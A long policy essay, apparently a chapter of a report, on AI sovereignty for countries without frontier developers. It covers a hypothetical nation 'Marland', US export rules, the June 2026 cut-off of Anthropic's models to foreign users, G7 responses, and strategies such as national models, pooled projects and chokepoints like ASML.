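The new requirement exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as long as exporters file reports. If Marland joined the list, the American cloud company could still import chips without a licence, but a Marlander company would need one. The rule therefore favours the arrangement that gives Marland less control. In New Delhi, Kratsios had criticised the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule for preventing exports and putting partners such as India in a second tier. The bureau states that the government never enforced that rule. The new rule puts five countries in what looks very much like a second tier.

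Even if Marland owned the chips, it could not choose its customers freely. Under the same rule, a data centre needs an American licence to start supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

The cloud operator has the most power over the centre. Its staff control the accounts and the software that assigns work to the chips, so they could lock out Marland's ministries quickly. IFP considers the ability to "revoke access if necessary" a security advantage against smugglers and hostile users, but the same controls would work against a friendly government in a trade dispute. The American government might order the company to use them, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

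The operator could normally read the data as well. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory and processing it in a protected part of the chip that the operator can't inspect. Kratsios promised "cryptographically protected confidentiality", which is a serious answer to worries about data. This also matters under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even on servers abroad. A provider without the key can't hand over readable data. Marland would still have to trust the American designers of the chips, though, and encryption wouldn't prevent the operator from shutting off the service, which could leave the tax office unable to use its records.

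Marland has the most control over the model. Its engineers can adapt their copy of the file as they like, and nobody can recall it. Someone at the cloud company could secretly replace the version on the servers, but Marland could keep the original elsewhere and compare the two. A flaw that was in the model from the start would be harder to find. IFP suggests including "sovereign evaluations toolkits" in export packages, so that buyers can test American models for themselves.

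Marland also has some leverage because the data centre is on its territory, so it could cut the electricity or seize the building. But a seized data centre is not much use without the people and software that run it, and the DFC sells insurance against expropriation, which would reduce the investors' losses.

An Indian official would probably give Marland some credit for the language work and for keeping its data in the country. A French official would object that every important layer comes from American companies, which are all subject to one foreign government. Kratsios might well call the centre sovereign, but his definition includes owning the technology, and Marland rents the most important layer.

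A Marlander operator would be better by all three standards, if the country had the engineers. Otherwise Marland could have its own staff run a second, much smaller centre, with copies of the model and the most important records. This might keep the hospitals and the tax office working during a dispute, though it would not make the country independent.

### Dependence and self-sufficiency

Critics say the American offer will make other countries more dependent. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that a handful of American companies largely control the supply chains behind Indian and European AI, and that India and Europe will become "even more entrenched" unless they start to reduce their dependence. In *India & the Olympics of AI*, a commentary for Harvard's Ash Center, McKey writes that the rhetoric of sovereignty in New Delhi "masked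 a reality of dependence". McKey cites the prominence of American firms in the big investment announcements and India's decision to join Pax Silica.

IFP, which supports the programme, makes the critics' point even more plainly when it recommends cloud services partly because subscriptions "align commercial success with long-term dependence on American infrastructure". Kratsios told the summit that the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in". He may have meant it, but the companies in the consortia will earn more from customers who find it hard to leave. IFP also warns that many importers may find long-term partnerships coercive and advises officials not to talk about American "dominance" abroad.

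Kratsios answers that waiting is worse, because a country that insists on building everything first may fail, and its schools and hospitals go without AI in the meantime. That is a good argument for buying American technology now, but not for accepting a contract that makes leaving difficult. Marland could insist on software that runs on other clouds, a right to take over the data centre, and a second supplier for its most important services. Brookings and its partner, the Centre for European Policy Studies, recommend a similar approach called "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, fixes what it can afford to fix, and spreads its purchases among suppliers whose products work together.

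The critics have also not shown that the export programme itself makes countries more dependent. If it mostly approves deals that companies would have made anyway, as Winter-Levy and Tawil fear, the dependence would have grown without it.

Kratsios also argued that complete self-containment "is unrealistic for any country". He is right, and the programme's rules reflect this by allowing up to 49 percent of the hardware value in an "American" package to be foreign. The Brookings researchers make the slightly weaker claim that controlling the full stack is infeasible for "most" countries.

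But few of Kratsios's opponents want complete self-containment. Open Future wants governments to begin reducing their dependence, and the Indian finance ministry's economists have already rejected the frontier race as too expensive. No country can make everything, but that is a poor reason to buy every layer from the same one. A government could combine American chips with a European cloud operator and a model adapted at home. It would still depend on foreign suppliers, but no single foreign government could easily shut everything down.

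Home-built systems can also lock in their users. McKey points out that India's state-led approach could do this, with ministries rather than foreign companies in control. He thinks countries fear this kind of lock-in less than foreign dependence. But it would matter a good deal to a farmer who could not move her records out of a government app.

### Measuring sovereignty

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest measuring sovereignty with two shares. One is the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from domestic sources. The other is the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own, counted separately for each model generation. They compare AI sovereignty to air power, where a country that buys foreign jets but can't build them will always rely on a foreign partner. They call the measures notional and have not calculated them for real countries.

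If Marland uses ten units of computing power, four from its own machines and six from servers abroad, it scores 0.4 for computing. For frontier models it scores zero, as does every other middle power, because by definition none of them hosts a frontier developer. France and Kenya therefore get the same score on the second measure. The first measure doesn't account for quantity, so a country with one small domestic data centre and no foreign computing would get a perfect score. Clancy and Naugle deal with this by measuring national AI power separately.

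The national data centre would be difficult to score because its chips are in Marland but an American company runs them. Whether they count as domestic or foreign could change the result completely. The two shares also leave out control of data and the number of independent suppliers, which is what Macron's version of sovereignty is mostly about. A foreign open-weight model that nobody can take back doesn't count in Marland's favour either.

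IFP has proposed benchmarks for the export programme, including how soon data centres open, how fully customers use them and how many renew their cloud contracts. These measure American success. A high renewal rate could mean either that customers are satisfied or that they can't leave.

Ministers would probably learn more from an estimate of how long each public service could keep running if a particular supplier withdrew. Marland's tax office might keep working for years with a downloaded model on its own servers, but if the same model ran only in the American-operated centre, the office might have to stop sorting letters the day the supplier withdrew.

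## Dependence on American models: the access cut-off of June 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that ranked countries by how many advanced AI chips they could buy. The government never enforced it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and the company did so the same evening.

### The chip tiers of January 2025

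The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published a week before it left office, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country fell in the middle tier, capped at roughly 50,000 of these chips through 2027 unless its government or the buyer reached a special arrangement with Washington.

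India was in the middle tier, along with Switzerland, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule split the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle tier. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier with countries that have no alliance with the United States.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Kratsios was still complaining about the rule in New Delhi nine months later.

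Under the rule, companies would also have needed a licence to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models to most countries. Foreign customers could still have used those models over the internet, as most people do, while the parameters stayed on American servers. The order of June 2026 stopped this kind of use.

### From April to 12 June 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos in early April, it gave access only to selected companies and agencies, through Project Glasswing. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a model as good. In the May essay *Cut Off*, Leicht recalls how people in allied capitals scrolled through the list of partners and found only American corporations. OpenAI soon restricted access to a similar model. A few governments, including Britain's, could test Mythos, according to *US control of frontier AI looms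 over NATO summit* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article that draws on Politico's reporting.

In early June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it.

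Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export.

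The letter cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor and said other public models could already do what had alarmed the government.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips. Anthropic's other models stayed available. In principle, partners that already had the April version of Mythos could therefore keep using it, though Chatham House describes the European Union as having lost the access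 it had just gained.

The June order had only two tiers, Americans and everyone else, whereas the chip rule had three. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release, but the order barred the institute's British staff from using it, just as it barred people in Russia.

### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

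| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public worldwide | Selected American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with officials on a new filter that blocked the reported technique. As its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out, the company also promised to give American officials early access to any model that is a real advance in areas relevant to national security, and to supply staff and computing power for government research. It had already been working with the government on an executive order about testing models before release.

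Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had first released Fable 5 three weeks earlier, without needing approval.

### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the order. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis joined them for a working lunch on the last day, along with the heads of smaller AI companies from the other member countries and India.

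Emmanuel Macron, the host, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He said he had pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep the best AI for itself. He also warned that American companies could lose value if access to their products could suddenly be cut off. To guard against such a loss of access, he promised more money for French AI.

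Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States for Europeans to use the best models safely, because the two used each other's technology and their financial systems were interconnected. This was probably the Europeans' best argument, because an attack that brings down a bank in Frankfurt could cause losses in New York within hours. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told reporters that the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", but that Europe also had to catch up. The National reports that the Europeans planned to avoid the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and to lobby for recognition as a trusted partner.

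Canada preferred to join an American-led group. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis used the lunch to propose a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that Mark Carney's government backed the idea. The lunch produced no binding result. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

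Some Europeans sympathized with Washington. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, said the Americans "were pushed and forced to take action" by Anthropic's own claims about its models. Domyn competes with Anthropic, but security specialists made the same point.

The G7 leaders adopted nine joint statements, none mainly about frontier AI. They addressed it in the statement on economic growth, where they asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", according to the text published by the G7 Information Centre. They also asked finance officials and regulators to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

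The wording was weak partly by design. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France had left off the agenda subjects that the United States would probably refuse to discuss, including broad rules for digital technology. This approach was awkward because the most urgent question was what the United States had just done.

### The "trusted partners" proposal

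The leaders discussed access in private. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters about a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the American ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates raised it mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

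If the partners were companies, a German bank could qualify while the German government's own security agency waited. If they were countries, Washington would have to rank friendly countries again, as it did in the chip rule. Japan and Britain would presumably rank high, but India, which attended Evian as a guest, would have reason to fear being placed in the middle tier again.

At the end of the summit, Macron described a broader and vaguer plan for "a platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards and share information about security (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). Ministers were to finalise it in September. Macron told reporters that the leaders had agreed on this, but a platform for discussion would not give anyone access to a model.

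NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the models became available again. Beforehand, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they lack consensus, and expected the talks to take place on the sidelines. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, planned to send nobody. Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, said that she was going partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

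A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". Allies may have found this inconsistent, because the American government had barred them from two leading-edge models a few weeks earlier.

The G7's digital ministers discussed the security of frontier models in an online meeting on 20 October. Their chair's statement covers loss of control, hacking, weapons, and how governments might share information about risks and incidents. It raises the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, which is split among officials for technology, cyber security, finance and foreign affairs. The ministers did not decide to create the group, according to a Japanese report on the meeting, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The report does not mention an access scheme either. India, South Korea, Brazil,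 Kenya and Egypt joined only a separate session that day on protecting young people online.

As of early December 2026, no government seems to have announced a trusted-partners scheme. Foreign organisations still get restricted models through the companies' own programmes. At the end of June, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. So a ministry that wants a restricted model has to satisfy both the company and, in practice, the US government. There is apparently no published list of conditions for a country to qualify, and no promise that the United States would not withdraw access again.

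### The case for a buyer's market

Before June 2026, many people in middle powers doubted that anyone would refuse to sell them AI. Developers spend enormous sums on training and need revenue from as many customers as possible. Several companies offer similar models, so an unhappy buyer can switch. On this view, middle powers don't need to own a frontier developer, because developers will compete for their business.

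Forethought, a research group, relies partly on this argument when it urges middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American firms. It thinks AI developers would benefit, since a bigger market brings them more customers and higher prices. Buyers would benefit if, as Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* expects, competition among developers remains so intense that most of the profit goes to other businesses, such as hardware makers and the firms that put models to use.

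AI Frontiers argues that a great power that dominated AI and mainly sought economic supremacy would rarely cut off supply altogether. It could gain more by subtly adjusting supply, as large oil exporters have done. Buyers would still be exposed to pressure, but they would probably keep their access to AI.

### Leicht's reply

Leicht published *Cut Off* on 13 May, a month before the order. He argues that limited computing power, security concerns and American policy will make access to the best models scarce, and that being an "interested buyer" will then do little to secure it.

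He begins his point about computing power by contrasting AI with ordinary software. Once Microsoft has written a program, another copy costs it almost nothing, so it gains from every sale. But a frontier model needs chips and electricity for every answer, and a developer has a limited supply of both.

Suppose a developer's data centres can answer 100 million requests an hour. American customers send 70 million and Marland sends 10 million. Turning Marland away would leave more of the developer's chips idle and lose it income, so Marland can bargain. If American demand then rises to 110 million, the developer can sell all its capacity at home, and refusing Marland costs it only whatever Marland would have paid above the American price. Marland then has little bargaining power, though it needs the model as much as before.

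In Leicht's view, falling prices don't solve this problem, because they make last year's AI abilities cheap while the newest have become more expensive. A country that needs the newest abilities, for example to defend a power grid, has to compete with everyone else who wants them.

Security is another reason to restrict sales. Developers want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and stop rivals from training cheaper models on their models' answers. Leicht expects stricter identity checks and terms of access that depend on the customer's location. He also expects the American government, once it controls access for security reasons, to use that control in unrelated disputes, as the Trump administration has done with other kinds of leverage.

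He predicts that American security agencies will get a new model first, followed by trusted defenders, most of them American, and then companies that pass strict checks. He expects everyone else to get a limited version or wait several months.

### How the two arguments fared in June

The companies plainly wanted foreign customers, which largely fits the buyer's-market argument. Anthropic protested against the order, worked to get it lifted and put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the day after the order ended. At Evian, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to favour fair access for other countries, according to Chatham House.

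But the argument assumes that the seller decides whether to sell. Anthropic had commercial reasons to serve its customers in Paris and Toronto, but a letter from the Commerce Department overrode them. Competition between suppliers also gave little protection for access to the most advanced models, because the main rivals answer to the same government. At about the same time, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. A French bank that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI for its newest model would have met the same obstacle.

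Buyers who did not need the most capable models still had plenty of choice. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, and Anthropic found that several of them could do what had worried the government. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Washington does not control, could do it too. Marland's tax office, which only needs to sort letters, would not have noticed the cut-off.

Foreign customers do not seem to have been the reason the order ended. The published steps were a better filter and a set of commitments to American officials, both of which Anthropic made for the US government. The company's American customers had also lost both models, and it was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so there was presumably domestic pressure as well. Macron's plea may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did.

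Leicht was right about security and about the American government. In the partial release of 26 June, selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, which looks very much like the start of the queue he expected. But Fable 5 returned to everyone quickly, whereas he expected most users to wait months for a new model.

The June order is poor evidence for Leicht's claim about computing power, because it had nothing to do with a shortage of chips. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers on most plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and then had to pay extra. That may have reflected scarce computing power, but companies also limit products to charge more for them. There is also no public evidence that the administration asked its allies for anything in return for lifting the order, so the bargaining Leicht fears has not yet happened with models, at least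 openly.

*Import Imperatives* warns of a government that assumes it will find AI "someplace" and ends up scrambling for access at the last moment. The opening dinner at Evian was much like this.

### A security measure or a demonstration of power

On the kindest interpretation, the government learned of a possible weakness in a very capable model, stopped foreigners from using it, helped to fix the problem and restored access within three weeks. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and had built Fable 5 on the same model. Peter Girnus, a cyber security researcher, thought the company had brought the order on itself by making its product sound like a weapon in every announcement. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports this view along with several much angrier reactions.

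This account does not explain why the order treated users differently by nationality. A criminal who could get around Fable 5's safeguards could do so as easily in the United States as abroad. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to act quickly and used the law they had, export controls, which are designed to restrict supply to foreigners rather than to recall a faulty product at home. That makes the order look less hostile to allies, but it should not reassure them much, because the same law will be the easiest one to use next time.

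Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which Trump had called a "radical left" and "woke" company and the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses. Dean Ball, who once worked for the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". The restrictions on OpenAI's models later that month suggest officials had a wider concern, though they don't rule out a grudge. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

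On the other interpretation, the cut-off proved that foreigners can use American models only as long as Washington consents. Restoring access three weeks later does little to weaken this, because Washington had still shown that it could take access away. The order came without warning, four months after Kratsios had told buyers of American AI "it's yours", and it made no exception for allies. On 22 June, while the order was still in force, the Five Eyes agencies issued their joint warning about AI-assisted hacking. Citizens of the four member countries other than the United States could not then use Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding the flaws that hackers exploit.

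Both interpretations can be true, because one concerns the government's motive and the other its power. The evidence mostly suggests that the government had a genuine security concern and handled it badly. It leaves no real doubt that the government can cut off access. Chatham House thinks the unpredictability is itself harmful, and that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the cooperation that everyone would need in a crisis. Ministers planning for the next ten years also have to allow for later administrations, which may use the same power for worse reasons.

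Eighteen days without the newest model can be a minor nuisance for a school system but is a more serious problem for a national cyber security centre. The next order could also last longer. Americans lost both models in June because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so the US government had a reason to settle the matter quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, as Leicht's stricter identity checks would allow, Washington could cut off foreign users without affecting American voters.

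## What a country without a frontier developer can do

Foreign governments could do little about the American order of June 2026 while it was in force, but over several years they have more options. They can build a national model, pool their resources to build a better one, control a chokepoint that American developers depend on, or concentrate on adopting foreign models quickly. In *The AI Divide*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) argue that a middle power needs both secure access to the best models and something valuable to sell in an economy that runs on them. A chokepoint could in principle provide both, which explains much of its appeal.

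### Building a national model

South Korea has one of the most ambitious national projects. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to build a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages until two were left.

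Four teams reached the second evaluation. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Motif, a start-up, scored 47, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG AI Research with 31. The ministry then eliminated Motif, which officials said had done less well on usability. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users gave the rest. This weighting is sensible for choosing software for public offices but odd for a project with a performance target.

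The teams have also had very little compute. The ministry put the cost of renting GPUs for the three remaining teams at about 120 billion won (roughly $89 million) over six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. Anthropic pays its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, according to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*. The Korean sum would cover about two days of that rent.

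Korean officials changed their plans after Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026. In October they announced a separate frontier project, to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won of public money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government will take shares in the venture rather than give grants, so that the public can receive part of any returns. Participating companies must match the government's investment.

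| Project | Chips | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Korean national model project, each of two finalists, 2027 | 1,000 GPUs | about $60 million a year, at the 2026 rental estimate |
| Korean frontier project, from 2027 | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | $3.5 billion of public money, plus private funds |
| OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, December 2025 | about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips | not published by site |
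| Anthropic's rental from xAI, 2026 | one cluster | $15 billion a year |

The Korean chips will be newer, so the counts are only a rough guide. But Abilene is one site of one company, and it had ten times as many chips more than a year before the Korean project is due to begin. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the Abilene figure and describes a 100-megawatt data centre as too small to train a frontier model. Abilene used about 200 megawatts for its 100,000 chips. At that ratio, Korea's 10,000 chips would need about 20 megawatts, or about 40 if the newer chips each use twice as much power.

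The ministry's stated aim, more modest than the project's name suggests, is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, whose developers also have to work with limited chips. That may be achievable, but it is less clear who would use the resulting model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and agencies to choose a successful frontier model over the older national one. By the same reasoning, they would choose an American model over both for as long as they could get one.

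Projects in France, Canada and Germany face the same problem. Winter-Levy and Leicht saw no sign that Mistral or Cohere was closing the gap with the American and Chinese leaders. In October 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, an open-weight model for German and English. *Kolibri and Europe's Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) is more about the researchers, industrial investors and cloud services around the model than about the model. That ecosystem is probably the best argument for small national projects, because a country that has trained even a mediocre model has people who know how to train models. The Korean government gives a similar reason for not abandoning its first competition.

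Cyron and Jitsev make a more ambitious proposal in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*. After the New Delhi summit, Leicht warned that such efforts could "fail painfully slowly". A government that spends years trying to reach the frontier may neglect to negotiate access to foreign models or invest in its supply-chain industries, and may find the project politically impossible to cancel.

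In *The Moonshot*, Leicht also argues against aiming for a model a few months behind the best. If Washington restricts the best models, a second-rate one doesn't replace them, and developers abroad can no longer learn from the best models' answers. If Washington doesn't restrict them, the country could have bought the better model. This argument leaves out a temporary cut-off, which is what happened in June 2026, when access stopped without warning and came back within three weeks. A slightly older domestic model would have been useful in the meantime, and might make the threat of a future cut-off less effective. Leicht accepts that such models have some uses and would encourage private companies to make them, but he objects to treating them as a national strategy.

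### Pooling resources

Leicht's own plan for reaching the frontier needs a group of governments and about $500 billion over four years. He published it in June 2026, days after the American order. The governments would set up a single developer, organised like a private company and run by well-known researchers. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the developer. The public would own shares in it, as European governments did in the aircraft maker Airbus.

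| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About three million chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industry on side, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers for the first phase | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

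The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says his numbers could be "off by a lot", and the staff costs look generous. He allows $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or more than $3 million per person per year, because the project could not offer shares likely to rise sharply in value. He also budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year, which would come to less than $5 billion over four years. But staff make up only an eighth of the total, and the estimate depends mostly on the price of chips.

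At $125 billion a year, the project would spend less than a fifth of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies are putting into compute in 2026. Leicht considers this comparison misleading, because those companies also need chips to serve billions of users, while a new developer could spend its first years on research. A more serious difficulty is that the project would have to buy its chips from Nvidia and, at first, its coding agents from the American companies it meant to compete with. Washington could block both sales, and it could also offer one member a private deal on data centres and chips in return for leaving the project.

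Leicht thinks the likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. That would leave out three of the countries with the most to contribute.

The case for pooling assumes that the best models will be decisive for wealth and security and that the United States cannot be trusted to share them. Leicht argues that every cheaper strategy will work only if one of these assumptions turns out to be wrong. He told Reed (2026) on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the project's $500 billion cost "isn't actually that much money" for a large group of rich democracies. But he added that probably no treasury would happily pay its share, because the project has no business case and is exposed to American pressure. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion with every six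 months of delay, so by his estimate it had reached roughly $600 billion by December 2026.

The evidence so far does not fully support Leicht's premises. The June order showed that access is unreliable, but the best models have proved decisive in only a few fields, especially hacking. A treasury official could agree that Leicht's reasoning is valid and still reasonably wait for more evidence before borrowing on this scale.

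No group of middle powers seems to have begun a joint project to build a frontier model. The nearest is probably the European Union's AI Gigafactories, a plan for large shared computing clusters. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, construction had not begun on any gigafactory a year later, and the Commission had delayed its formal call for proposals. In October 2026 Britain and Germany launched an industrial technology corridor under their Kensington Treaty, covering AI, robotics, fusion energy and quantum technologies (Tech.eu, *UK and Germany launch industrial tech corridor to accelerate AI and deeptech*, 2026). The corridor may help companies in both countries, but it isn't a plan for a joint frontier model.

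Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a different kind of pool, a "compute coalition" of democracies that would include the United States. Members would speed up approvals for one another's data centres, invest together in scarce materials and share research on safety. This is much cheaper than Leicht's project. Because the United States would be a member, the coalition would not provoke Washington, but it would not protect the other members from it either. Brookings researchers also want middle powers to act collectively, but with the more limited goal of keeping a choice between American and Chinese technology.

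### Holding a chokepoint

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, suggests that middle powers should first pool what they already have. The proposal draws on an article by Judith Dada in *The Economist*, which listed Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. A coalition would offer or withhold these together in return for access to American models. If it held, its members would save $500 billion. If it fell apart, they would have learned cheaply that a joint developer would probably have fallen apart too.

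Among countries without a frontier developer, the Netherlands has the best asset. ASML, a company near Eindhoven, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Without them, manufacturers couldn't make the chips that American developers use.

If the Dutch government ordered ASML to stop supplying factories that make chips for American AI companies, the factories could keep using the machines they already had, and the lack of new ones would only hurt their plans to expand. They would suffer much sooner from losing spare parts and visits from ASML's engineers. Winter-Levy and Leicht stress this continuing need for ASML's expertise because it lets the company keep its leverage after a sale.

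They also judge that the United States could not quickly build its own EUV industry. ASML took about two decades to go from early research to machines that factories could use for mass production. A competitor with plenty of money and a working example to study might be faster, but it would still need years, which is a long time in AI.

The Dutch threat would be powerful, but the Dutch government would have great trouble carrying it out. The factories that make Nvidia's processors and most of the memory for them are in Taiwan and South Korea, so it would hurt other middle powers first. European companies need the same chips, and ASML would lose its biggest customers. ASML also makes a crucial part of each machine, the light source, in San Diego, so Washington could respond by stopping exports of that part.

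Washington could also respond outside the chip industry, by raising tariffs, sharing less intelligence or casting doubt on its commitment to European defence. American officials have linked unrelated issues before. In December 2025 they reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain because of a dispute about food safety standards. The Netherlands has no comparable threats to make in return. guywj concludes that ASML has given the Dutch almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, and has mainly attracted more American pressure.

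In *The Moonshot*, Leicht proposes a narrower threat, in which the coalition would withhold machines and materials only if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the joint developer. Nvidia wants more customers and depends on those supplies, so it would have reason to lobby the American government for the coalition. This seems more plausible than demanding access to restricted models, since the request is smaller and a very influential American company would want it granted. But the coalition could not then use the same supplies to bargain for anything else.

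South Korea could disrupt AI chip production faster by withholding memory chips than the Netherlands could by withholding chipmaking machines. Every advanced AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, so a halt in shipments would reduce production within months. Only three companies make it in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Micron could still supply the United States, but it couldn't quickly replace the other two. Silicon Continent notes that Nvidia and the big cloud companies already have multi-year contracts with the memory makers, and that a government that interfered with those contracts would frighten customers it wanted to keep. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence.

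For now, chokepoints are more useful as a source of income and goodwill than as a threat, but a government can lose them by selling too early, as Leicht warned after New Delhi. A ministry that expects AI to stay much as it is might let a foreign buyer take over an equipment maker or a robotics firm for what looks like a good price, then discover a few years later that it had given up its best bargaining asset. Data is especially easy to waste. Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that India's professional-services data could be valuable for years if the government attaches conditions to its use, but a company that has copied the data has no reason to come back.

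### Pax Silica

Many of the countries on Dada's list now belong to Pax Silica, a supply-chain group led by the United States, the country they might want to bargain with. The State Department launched the group in Washington on 12 December 2025, and Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its declaration that day. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India signed in February, during the New Delhi summit. By the end of July the group had about 26 member countries, including Germany, Italy, Sweden, the Philippines and Argentina, plus the European Union. Canada and Taiwan take part as observers. The Netherlands, which has the strongest chokepoint, joined in December 2025 as a "non-signing partner", an ambiguous status.

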